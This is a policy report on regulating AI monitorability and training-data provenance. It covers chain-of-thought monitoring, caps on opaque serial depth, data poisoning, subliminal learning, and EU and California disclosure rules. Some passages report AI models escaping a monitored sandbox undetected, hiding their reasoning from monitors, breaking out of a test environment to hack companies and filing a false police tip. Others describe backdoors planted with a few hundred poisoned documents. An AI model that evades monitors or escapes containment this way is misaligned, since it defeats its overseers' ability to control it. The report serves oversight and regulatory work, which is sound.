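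In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI then studied these influences more systematically, examining pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. They used two indirect measures: what a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models that had learned to predict text better could do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The team calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

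In December, UK AISI reported on its own tests of new models. It had warned in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of oversight would erode, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of them were weakening, some faster than expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about six minutes. These figures differ from the September ones, which matters for any threshold written into law.

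UK AISI also instructed models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions. The result suggests that monitoring actions is also becoming less reliable, which matters to drafters who hope to rely on it instead of the chain of thought.

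Architecture is one of several factors that affect monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and why. A rule on looping alone would not address the effects of better pre-training and more reinforcement learning. A rule on monitorability itself would cover all of these factors, but monitorability is much harder to measure than looping.

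### The case for a legal duty

In their position paper, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They also asked any company that released a new architecture without a readable chain of thought to explain the decision in the system card. OpenAI published extensive results for Astra. It also promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new evidence that its models are safe, but it did not say where the limit lies, which leaves the company free to move it.

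O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not accept less scrutiny in exchange for greater capability. They cite several incidents from 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

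The concern applies to the bank too. If its decision agent wrongly refuses an applicant, the fault could lie in the intake summary, the bank's instructions or the supplier's model. A readable record may help a court divide the blame. Without one, each firm can blame another, and the supplier may benefit from having made its model harder to read. A legislature could avoid some of this by making the bank liable for any wrongful refusal, whatever the cause. That would compensate the applicant, but it wouldn't show the bank what to fix or help in cases that depend on what somebody knew or intended.

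### Five possible rules

The rules below run roughly from the least to the most restrictive.

| Rule | What the drafter must define | Who can measure it | How a developer could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose architecture changes | Which changes count, and which models, including internal ones | The developer, or an auditor with access to design documents and staff | Describe the change too vaguely to be of use, or report it only after release |
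| Report a monitorability score | The tests, the monitor and how much reasoning the model may write | The developer, or an evaluator who can read the raw reasoning | Pick favourable tests and settings |
| Meet a minimum score | The same, plus the threshold and the uses it covers | An independent evaluator with unpublished tests | Train the model on the tests, or train its reasoning to look informative |
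| Cap unreadable computation | The unit of depth, and what counts as readable | Anyone with the full design and the loop settings | Label an internal state as readable, or certify a low loop count and raise it later |
| Ban a design | The design, precisely enough to recognise variants | An auditor with access to the code | Build an equivalent that falls outside the definition |

Disclosure rules are the easiest to defend, and the most detailed proposal comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes, because a company can still abandon a prototype easily. Outsiders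 would verify the reports without needing to see the design. They could interview employees, who would also have a channel for reporting false statements. This would protect trade secrets fairly well, but it depends on employees being willing to speak. The model report that developers submit under the EU's code of practice would be a natural place for the disclosure.

A score allows comparison between models, but a drafter has to know how evaluators produce it. Guan, Wang and colleagues use three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In intervention tests, they change something, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In process tests, the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took, and in outcome-property tests it has to detect a feature of the result, such as cheating. In its basic form, their score, g-mean²,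 is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72, while one that flags everything would score zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data and code for these tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so anyone can run many of them. But the tests require the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI hides from customers. UK AISI received only summaries through the ordinary customer interface, and on long tasks up to 80% of those were missing. The bank could not measure the score of the model it buys, so the duty has to fall on the developer or on an evaluator with special access. Scores also go out of date quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and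 that’s good*, but six months later Astra had much less difficulty controlling its own.

A minimum score creates an incentive that disclosure mostly avoids, because the easiest way to reach the score may be to reward reasoning that looks informative. Korbak and colleagues warn that such training can make the text a less faithful account of how the model reached its decision. Any minimum would therefore need to come with a rule against grading the chain of thought in training. Even a careful company can break that rule by accident. OpenAI once graded chains of thought unintentionally, and concluded after investigating that the effects were unlikely to have been substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. Such outside review is a good model for enforcement,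 since the regulator would otherwise have to rely on the company's own account.

The drafter could also limit the minimum to particular uses. Astra became easier to monitor when it reasoned for longer, so a bank might comply by running its decision agent at a setting that produces longer reasoning, at some extra cost per application. A minimum for particular uses seems more workable than one threshold for every use of a model. Korbak and colleagues prefer an overall judgement to a fixed number. Their example is a training method that makes a model much safer but slightly harder to monitor, which a developer might reasonably accept.

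A regulator needs a way to measure unreadable computation before it can cap it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. The paper calculates upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and presents an automated method for calculating them for other models. If a regulator capped depth at twice that of an ordinary 100-layer model, the looped model described earlier could run its block four times (200 layers) but not five (240).

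Counting layers is a simplification, because each layer contains several operations in sequence. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, needs about 400 operations per token by one estimate. Engineers can also rewrite the same computation in a form that counts as shallower. Redwood Research therefore wants each company to publish its counting method and apply it to models with public weights, so that the company can report its own figure as a multiple of a known one. Experts disagree on where to set a cap. One researcher's definition of a model that still relies mainly on text allows up to 100,000 operations between readable steps, while another thinks problems start at a small fraction of that number. For now, a depth figure would work better as a trigger for outside testing than as a cap. Above a set multiple, the developer would have to let outsiders test the model's monitorability before using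 it widely.

A ban is hardest to justify for looping, where a model runs the same layers more than once. It would forbid a 32-layer model looped twice but allow a 64-layer model of about the same depth. A ban makes more sense for designs that remove the readable step altogether, such as those in which agents from different firms exchange internal states instead of messages. The regulator could require those agents to use text at a boundary that both firms can identify.

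### Memory in vectors and learning in use

A cap on depth per token would also miss reasoning that a model stores and uses later. The bank's agents might keep notes in ordinary text, such as "employer confirmed the salary on 3 May", which a loan officer could read and correct. A developer could instead store memories as vectors, long lists of numbers that the model reads directly. Vectors may hold more information in less space, but the officer could not tell whether one recorded the applicant's salary or ethnicity. Redwood Research asks companies to disclose whether they store shared memories in this form and whether agents pass parts of their internal state to each other. It notes that some kinds of sharing would add little to the measured depth but still allow communication that nobody can read.

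A regulator might require that any memory affecting a decision about a person be stored as text. The developer could appear to comply by keeping a text summary for inspection while the model used the vectors. An auditor can check for this by editing the text and seeing whether the decision changes. If the auditor halves the salary in the summary and the agent's answer never changes, the agent is probably relying on something else.

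Models that keep learning in use pose a further problem, because their weights change after the regulator has tested them. The failure rates calculated earlier would then apply only to the version tested. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that some forms of continual learning would let unwritten reasoning build up over a whole task without any fixed limit, and that the models might eventually develop concepts that text does not convey. This is speculative, but the remedy doesn't depend on it. A developer could keep dated copies of the weights, so that an earlier version can be restored, and repeat the tests after a set amount of change. A model that learns separately at each of twenty banks would require twenty sets of copies and tests, which is a reason to ask whether the banks need continual learning at all.

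### AI that does not act

All these rules assume that developers will keep building agents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who also co-wrote the 2025 position paper, has proposed an alternative he calls Scientist AI. It would develop explanations of the world from data and answer questions with probabilities, but have no goals of its own and take no actions. At the bank, it might estimate the chance that an applicant will default and list the possible explanations, leaving the decision to a loan officer. Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using it to estimate whether an agent's next action would cause harm, and to block the action if the risk is too high.

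This design addresses the motive for hiding something, whereas readable reasoning only helps overseers notice the hiding. It would be difficult to turn into a rule, because anyone can wrap a question-answering model in software that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer, and the result behaves much like an agent. A rule would therefore have to cover the whole system, including its permissions, as well as how the developer trained the model. A general requirement would also meet strong resistance, because companies buy agents for their ability to act. It might be acceptable for a few uses, such as monitors that watch other AI systems.

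### Gaps in the record, frozen designs and foreign rivals

Written reasoning is an incomplete record, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. A model can reach a decision in its internal states and write an innocent account of it. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem. No rule should therefore accept a clean chain of thought as proof of safety. Incompleteness is a weaker argument against preserving the text, since investigators still want loan officers' notes even though those are incomplete too. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability by everything an overseer can examine, including actions and outputs, and a monitorability score should cover the same evidence.

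Some evidence supports the worry that a cap would freeze design. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* examines a version of Gemma that repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing it token by token. Its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, so almost any cap would exclude it. But that figure counts the intermediate drafts as unreadable, and it would be much lower if people could interpret them. Looped models may also have readable intermediate steps. One commenter on the LessWrong post about Astra looked at what a small looped model would have written after each repetition, and found the same token every time in over 95% of cases. An overseer could concentrate on the cases where the token changed, though a single token reveals much less than a paragraph of reasoning. A fair rule would let developers earn a higher limit by showing that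 outsiders can read the intermediate steps. This is another reason to prefer a threshold that triggers testing to a fixed ceiling.

Rivals abroad might not follow such rules, and the basic technique is public. A country can still apply the rules to any model that a company sells or uses within its borders, so a foreign developer that wants the bank's business would have to comply. It cannot apply them to models that a foreign company or government uses only at home. How much this matters depends on the rule. Disclosure takes a little time and requires a developer to give up some secrecy, while a strict cap could reduce its models' performance and leave it behind a competitor without one. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats the prospect of a race to the bottom as a central problem. Pachocki has also warned of "a race into unmonitorability" and wants governments to make international coordination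 a top priority. He also calls for mandatory safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Governments would need a common way of measuring depth and monitorability before they could negotiate such standards, and a domestic disclosure rule would give them practice in using one.

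## What regulators need to know about training data

A rule on architecture can help overseers follow a model's reasoning, but what the model has learned depends largely on its training data. A regulator who tests only the finished model can miss some of the problems that data causes. Researchers have studied training data that contains planted documents, data written by another model, and data from which the developer has removed a subject. In each case, the outcome depends on facts that the developer could have recorded but that a tester would find very hard to work out afterwards.

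### Planted documents

Attackers who poison training data often want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The model therefore passes tests that don't include the trigger. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. That would protect large models, because even a small percentage of their data is an enormous amount of text.

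Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pre-training 72 models. Most of the team worked at UK AISI, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, meant to teach the model to write gibberish in response to the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

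The number of planted examples, not their share of the data, also mattered most when the team fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a small set of examples). This held even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. So a bank that fine-tunes a bought model on its own loan files needs to keep a record of those files too.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may take more documents to plant. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a second backdoor, and the study did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that behaviour planted in pre-training can survive clean post-training and that ordinary capability tests do not reveal it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned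 through Computational Propaganda*, found that text that outsiders add to web pages can get through the usual collection and cleaning steps, although post-training removed much of its effect. Larger models were more vulnerable in the first of these studies but kept less of the effect in the second. Neither study trained a model close to the size of the leading ones, so it is uncertain how much either result applies to them.

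A record-keeping rule that exempted any source below 1% of the training data would have exempted every planted document in Souly and colleagues' experiment. A random inspection would probably miss them too, because there are so few. But a developer can record where each batch of data came from, when and how it collected the batch, and whether strangers could have edited the source before then. If somebody later discovers that a website was compromised in a particular month, the developer can look up which models might have been affected. Without dates, it would have to suspect every model trained on data from that site.

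### Traits that pass from one model to another

A developer could read every document in a data set and still miss a problem that comes from the model that generated the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. After removing any output that hinted at the trait, they trained a student model on the rest. The student often acquired the trait if it shared a base model with the teacher. They also found the effect when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

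*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect but found it uneven. Each student model was trained on 10,000 examples. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, training on its number lists raised the share of answers in which Alibaba's Qwen model named him from about 0.06% to about 78%. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. However, the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and nearly absent in a third model, Ministral. Training on lists from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals.

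*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. LoRA is a cheaper way to fine-tune a model, which leaves its original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In the paper's experiments on small open models, subliminal learning depended on how many weights LoRA added, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so those results cannot show whether the effect occurs without LoRA. For now, the risk looks greatest when a firm adapts a model with a cheap method like LoRA, as a bank or its supplier probably would.

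The same experiments show how a test can miss an acquired trait. Developers usually give a model a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. One student model, which had learned from a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% when tested without a system prompt. A regulator who tests a model without the customer's usual instructions could therefore miss misbehavior that appears in use.

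Evidence fairly consistently links the transfer of traits between models to a shared base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested three animal preferences between two unrelated models, in both directions, and found no transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites an exception in which traits passed between different models when the teacher model answered a broad range of questions. Regulators therefore have good reason to look more closely when models share a base model, but they can't rule out transfer between models that don't.

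A model can also influence a student without writing any of its training data. In reinforcement learning, developers often have one model grade another's answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a grading model's preference can reach the student through the scores alone. It detected no transfer when the grader and student were built on different models. A record should therefore name the models that graded the data as well as those that wrote it. It should also include the instructions those models received, because in many of these experiments the teacher's trait came only from its system prompt.

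### Removing hazardous text before training

Developers can also use training data to prevent problems. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing hazardous biology from the data keeps a model from learning it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using either the original data or filtered data. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version passed flagged documents to a small classifier and used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

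The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge but much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone make bioweapons. When the team then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing subject, they withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards added after pre-training.

One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous material. It performed about as well as filtering in ordinary tests. But after the team trained the models further on harmless Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. So two models with similar scores on a safety test can behave very differently after a customer adapts them. A regulator could detect this difference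 by running a further training experiment, or much more easily by asking how the developer made the model safe.

Rathi and Radford (2026) refined the method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, but even the largest model was small, and medicine may not be a perfect substitute.

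A drafter should not treat "filtered" as a general mark of safety. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In other researchers' experiments, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. Replacing hazardous text with false information also did little to help, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject.

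The record needs to state what the filter was designed to detect, how it worked, how much data it removed and at which stage of training it was used. Leading developers had begun to mention filtering by 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer gave precise details on these points or on how it had checked the results.

### What the record should contain

Suppose a supplier makes the bank's scoring model by fine-tuning a base model called Larch on 40,000 examples. The table shows the record a rule could require, with an invented entry for each item.

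| Item | What the developer should record | Entry for the scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who held the data, and whether outsiders could edit it | 28,000 loan files from 12 banks, which outsiders could not edit; 12,000 model-written case summaries |
| Date and method of collection | When and how the developer obtained each batch | Banks exported the files on 2–9 March 2026; the supplier generated the summaries on 14 April |
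| Legal basis | The licence, contract, consent or legal exception | Data-sharing contracts with the banks; the writing model's licence permits training on its output |
| Filtering | The target, the method, the share removed and the stage | Removed duplicates (6% of files) and applicants' names before fine-tuning |
| Labelling | Who or what labelled the data, and on what instructions | Bank staff marked each file "repaid" or "defaulted" under a written guide |
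| Share written by models | A percentage, and how the developer measured it | 30%, counted from the generation log |
| Models that wrote or graded the data | Name, version and instructions | Larch Chat 2 wrote and graded the summaries; the supplier saved its system prompt |
| Lineage of the base model | The base model and each later stage of training, with the method | Larch, fine-tuned with LoRA; Larch Chat 2 also comes from Larch |

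An examiner should notice the last two entries. The scoring model and the model that wrote its summaries share a base, and the supplier used LoRA, so subliminal learning is possible. This does not prove that anything has gone wrong, but the examiner could ask the supplier to fine-tune a second copy on summaries written by people or by an unrelated model, then compare the two copies' decisions on the same applicants. Cloud and colleagues used a similar comparison, and fine-tuning a second copy is fairly cheap.

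The lineage entry can also reveal hidden coupling, for example if the record for the bank's fraud agent leads back to Larch too.

The record should also include the legal basis for using the data, although none of these experiments connects it to a model's behaviour. If one of the 12 banks had no right to share its files, a court or regulator might order the supplier to stop using them. The supplier would then need to know which models had been trained on them.

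The share of training data written by models will be the hardest figure to provide. The supplier in the example can count its summaries, but nobody knows exactly how much of the text on the web comes from models. Regulators should accept an estimate if the developer explains the method, and should allow "unknown" as an answer, distinct from zero. Otherwise developers will make up a number. Regulators must also decide whether human text counts if a model has translated or polished it. Counting any text whose wording a model chose seems safest, because in the subliminal learning experiments the trait passed through data on unrelated subjects.

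A large developer cannot describe hundreds of millions of web pages by hand, but its software can log the address and download time of each page while staff write one entry for each batch. Each firm further down the supply chain could complete the entries for its own stage and pass the record on. The bank would then see which entries the maker of Larch had left blank, and could consider this before buying.

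### AI bills of materials

Software companies already use a similar document, the software bill of materials, which lists a product's components in a form that other programs can read. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists for every product that contains it. An AI bill of materials adds what an ordinary list would leave out. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026), the additions include the model's architecture and version, the sources of its training data and the conditions of access to them, and the settings used to run the model.

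Their format also identifies the model file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so the bank could confirm that the model it runs is the one its supplier described. A developer could also hash its data files so that an auditor could later check that nobody had altered them. But a hash only identifies a file, so it will still match if a supplier writes "no model-written text" next to a file full of it.

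Radanliev and colleagues tested their system in a simulated research environment with a model that predicts cancer outcomes. They report that the system reproduced records and results with 98.7% fidelity and cut manual oversight by 63%. Their model was much simpler than a language model, so these figures are little help in estimating the cost of documenting a web-sized data set. They also warn that existing tools that generate software lists often give different results for the same software. A regulator that wants to compare suppliers would need to specify which tool they must use or what test a tool must pass.

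*AIBoMGen* (2026) proposes a way to rely less on the developer's own account. A neutral platform runs the training and records the input files, settings and resulting model. This would make it difficult to train on one data set and document another. But the record covers only the training step, so it would not show how the developer had collected the data or which model had written it.

Governments have begun to agree on what an AI bill of materials should contain. The G7's first guidance on the subject (2026) sets out minimum elements, in addition to those for ordinary software. The guidance is voluntary but could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the text to change as AI develops (*Software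 bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). A drafter could adopt the common format and add any items from the table above that it lacks, which would spare suppliers from keeping a separate record for each country.

### Governing data before models

Some researchers would go beyond record-keeping and regulate data first. Singhal argues for this on grounds of responsibility in *The Conscience Fallacy* (November 2026). Developers' safety frameworks, and the laws that build on them, tend to treat a misbehaving model as the source of its own failure. Singhal objects that a model's judgement comes from the people who produced its data, ranked its outputs and wrote the principles it learned to follow. A flaw in any of these contributions reaches every copy of the model unless a later stage catches it. Regulators who examine only the model will keep adding safeguards to it without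 examining the source of the flaw.

Singhal also argues that data can override a model's safeguards. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow dataset of insecure code. The model then produced malicious advice on unrelated subjects and statements that AI should enslave humans. Someone who checked the data only for dangerous topics might have noticed only bad programming.

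Singhal wants governments to decide in advance what data developers may collect and train on, and for what purposes. Before training, developers would also state which sources they would combine and how they would rank outputs. Data is easy to copy and hide, so to help enforce these rules, authorities would detect and measure the large amounts of computing power used to train leading models. This would show that a company had trained a model but not what data it had used, so auditors would also look for traces of particular data sets. A national licensing authority would handle breaches. A developer that kept its methods secret would have to prove that its model had not caused a reported harm, which would give developers a strong incentive to keep good records.

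The plan suits the pre-training of very large models much better than fine-tuning. The GPT-4o experiment needed only a narrow data set, and fine-tuning of that kind uses too little computing power for authorities to notice. They would not notice the supplier of the bank's scoring model either. For such firms, a regulator would have to rely on a duty to keep records and on new tests after each round of training. Finished models still need testing, as Singhal accepts.

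The case for restricting data, and not just recording it, is most convincing for dangerous biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for work on shared filters that would keep weapons-related content out of training data. Filters work only if developers use them, whereas limiting access to the data would also hinder anyone trying to put the knowledge back into a filtered model. Some researchers already set such limits. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the text that their filters removed, and researchers must request access to the 24,453 documents the team used to try to re-teach its models. They also suggest that a company could keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database, which its model would consult only for trusted users.

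The main argument for these limits is that dangerous training data is expensive to assemble. The project that produced the 24,453 documents spent more than $200,000 on its data sets and tests, and that material is a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous data. A dangerous collection would probably require rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, however, that nobody yet understands how the effort of assembling such data relates to the harm it could do. Overly broad restrictions would also slow vaccine research, so they should apply to a short list of data types, and approved laboratories should be able to get access quickly.

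### Copying, synthetic data and unpredictable effects

Data is easy to copy, so restricting the original holder of a hazardous data set achieves little once it is online. Access limits are therefore most useful for results that nobody has published yet. Copying matters less for a record-keeping duty because the duty applies to the developer that trains on the data, however many other copies exist. That developer could still lie, so a regulator would need independent ways to check its records.

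Developers can also use models to generate training data. A company that has filtered a subject out of its data could reintroduce it, perhaps unintentionally, by training on text from a model trained on that subject. Regulators could identify this risk from a record of which models generated the text, especially if the record also described how those models' training data was filtered. Models probably cannot supply reliable laboratory measurements that nobody has made, which is another reason to concentrate access limits on new experimental data.

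Critics may also object, largely correctly, that knowing the source of data doesn't predict how a model will behave. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not say why Ministral was almost immune to subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a regulator who tested only for the teacher's trait might miss the related one. Banning all training on the output of related models would be hard to defend on this evidence, because distillation is a common way to make cheaper models and most of the traits in the experiments were harmless preferences in small models.

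A record of training data is useful even when it can't predict how a model will behave, because it helps the regulator choose what to test and the developer find the cause of a failure. As an example of the second use, *Bergson* (2026) fine-tuned one of the *Deep Ignorance* models on data that included hazardous biology, then calculated which tokens had contributed most to the model's knowledge of that subject. Removing those tokens damaged this knowledge about 21 times as much as removing random ones. A developer can do this only if it has kept the data and knows which model was trained on it.

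The evidence comes closest to supporting a binding condition for openly released models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. A regulator could require their developers to filter a defined set of hazardous biology material out of the training data before pre-training. Filtering adds little to the cost of training, its effect survives considerable tampering, and the developer cannot recall the weights if a weaker safeguard fails. The condition should name the subject to filter and the tests the model must pass, but let the developer choose the filter, since better methods are still appearing.

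## Checking what developers say about their training data

A record of training data is useful only if somebody can check it. The supplier of the bank's scoring model might report that models produced 30% of its data when the real share was 60%, and the bank could not tell. A regulator can ask for a public summary, inspect the records behind it, read a random sample of the data, test the finished model for traces of particular texts, or demand cryptographic proof of how the developer trained it. Each method is generally harder to fake than the one before, but needs more access or preparation. The EU and California rely mainly on public summaries, while China relies on records and samples.

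### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including an openly released one, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks developers to give the amount of training text in one of three very broad ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They must also name every public data set they used that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or images. For pages they collected from the web themselves, they identify their crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

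The form asks for less about other sources. If a developer licensed data from publishers, it only has to confirm this and tick the types of data. It must name any models on the market that generated its synthetic data, including models that gave feedback during reinforcement learning. These names would help a regulator look for traits passed from one model to another. But the developer can leave out models that only cleaned the data or wrote captions for images, so some model-written text will go unreported.

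The list of domains could show a large newspaper that a developer had used its site. It probably wouldn't show this to the owner of a small blog, although the Commission recommends that developers tell such owners voluntarily if they ask. The list also wouldn't help much with the planted documents described earlier, since 250 pages could easily come from sites too small to appear on it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used particular works, so a false summary could pass if it looked complete.

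Developers were slow to comply. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but in January 2026 Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored the five documents they did find on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model, which may not have been meant as an official summary, scored 33% and 25%. Where the template asks about data collected from the web, Microsoft stated that it follows the law on personal information. The scores measure how well developers filled in the form. The researchers could not check whether the answers were true because they had no access to the data.

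The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and many more summaries appeared around that date. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the earlier study, gave most of them a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version, so nobody could work out which pages were in the data. The group's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

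Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had published no summary. A company that ignores repeated requests can be fined. The maximum fine for breaking the duty itself is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

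A publisher can see when a chatbot repeats its news, but to show that a developer trained on an article, it usually needs evidence that only the developer holds. This problem arose in a case before the EU's Court of Justice, in which the press publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court on 3 November 2026 that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini's models on the publisher's articles. He considered the questions about the chatbot's answers admissible, since Gemini had presumably used the articles to produce those answers. The court does not have to follow his advice.

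### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013 has required developers to summarize their training data since 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law applies to anyone, regardless of firm size, who offers Californians a generative AI system released since January 2022. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns or supplied the data sets, roughly how much data they contain, when the data was collected, whether any was bought or licensed, and whether it includes personal information or protected works. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial change that requires a new summary. But developers only have to state whether they used synthetic data, not which model generated it.

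The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it under its general unfair competition law. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and well short of details about particular data sets. OpenAI's summary groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

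Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's training data law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company also argues that the law is too vague and forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the required summaries as probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one judge asked where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the disclosure duty remains in force.

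### Inspecting the records

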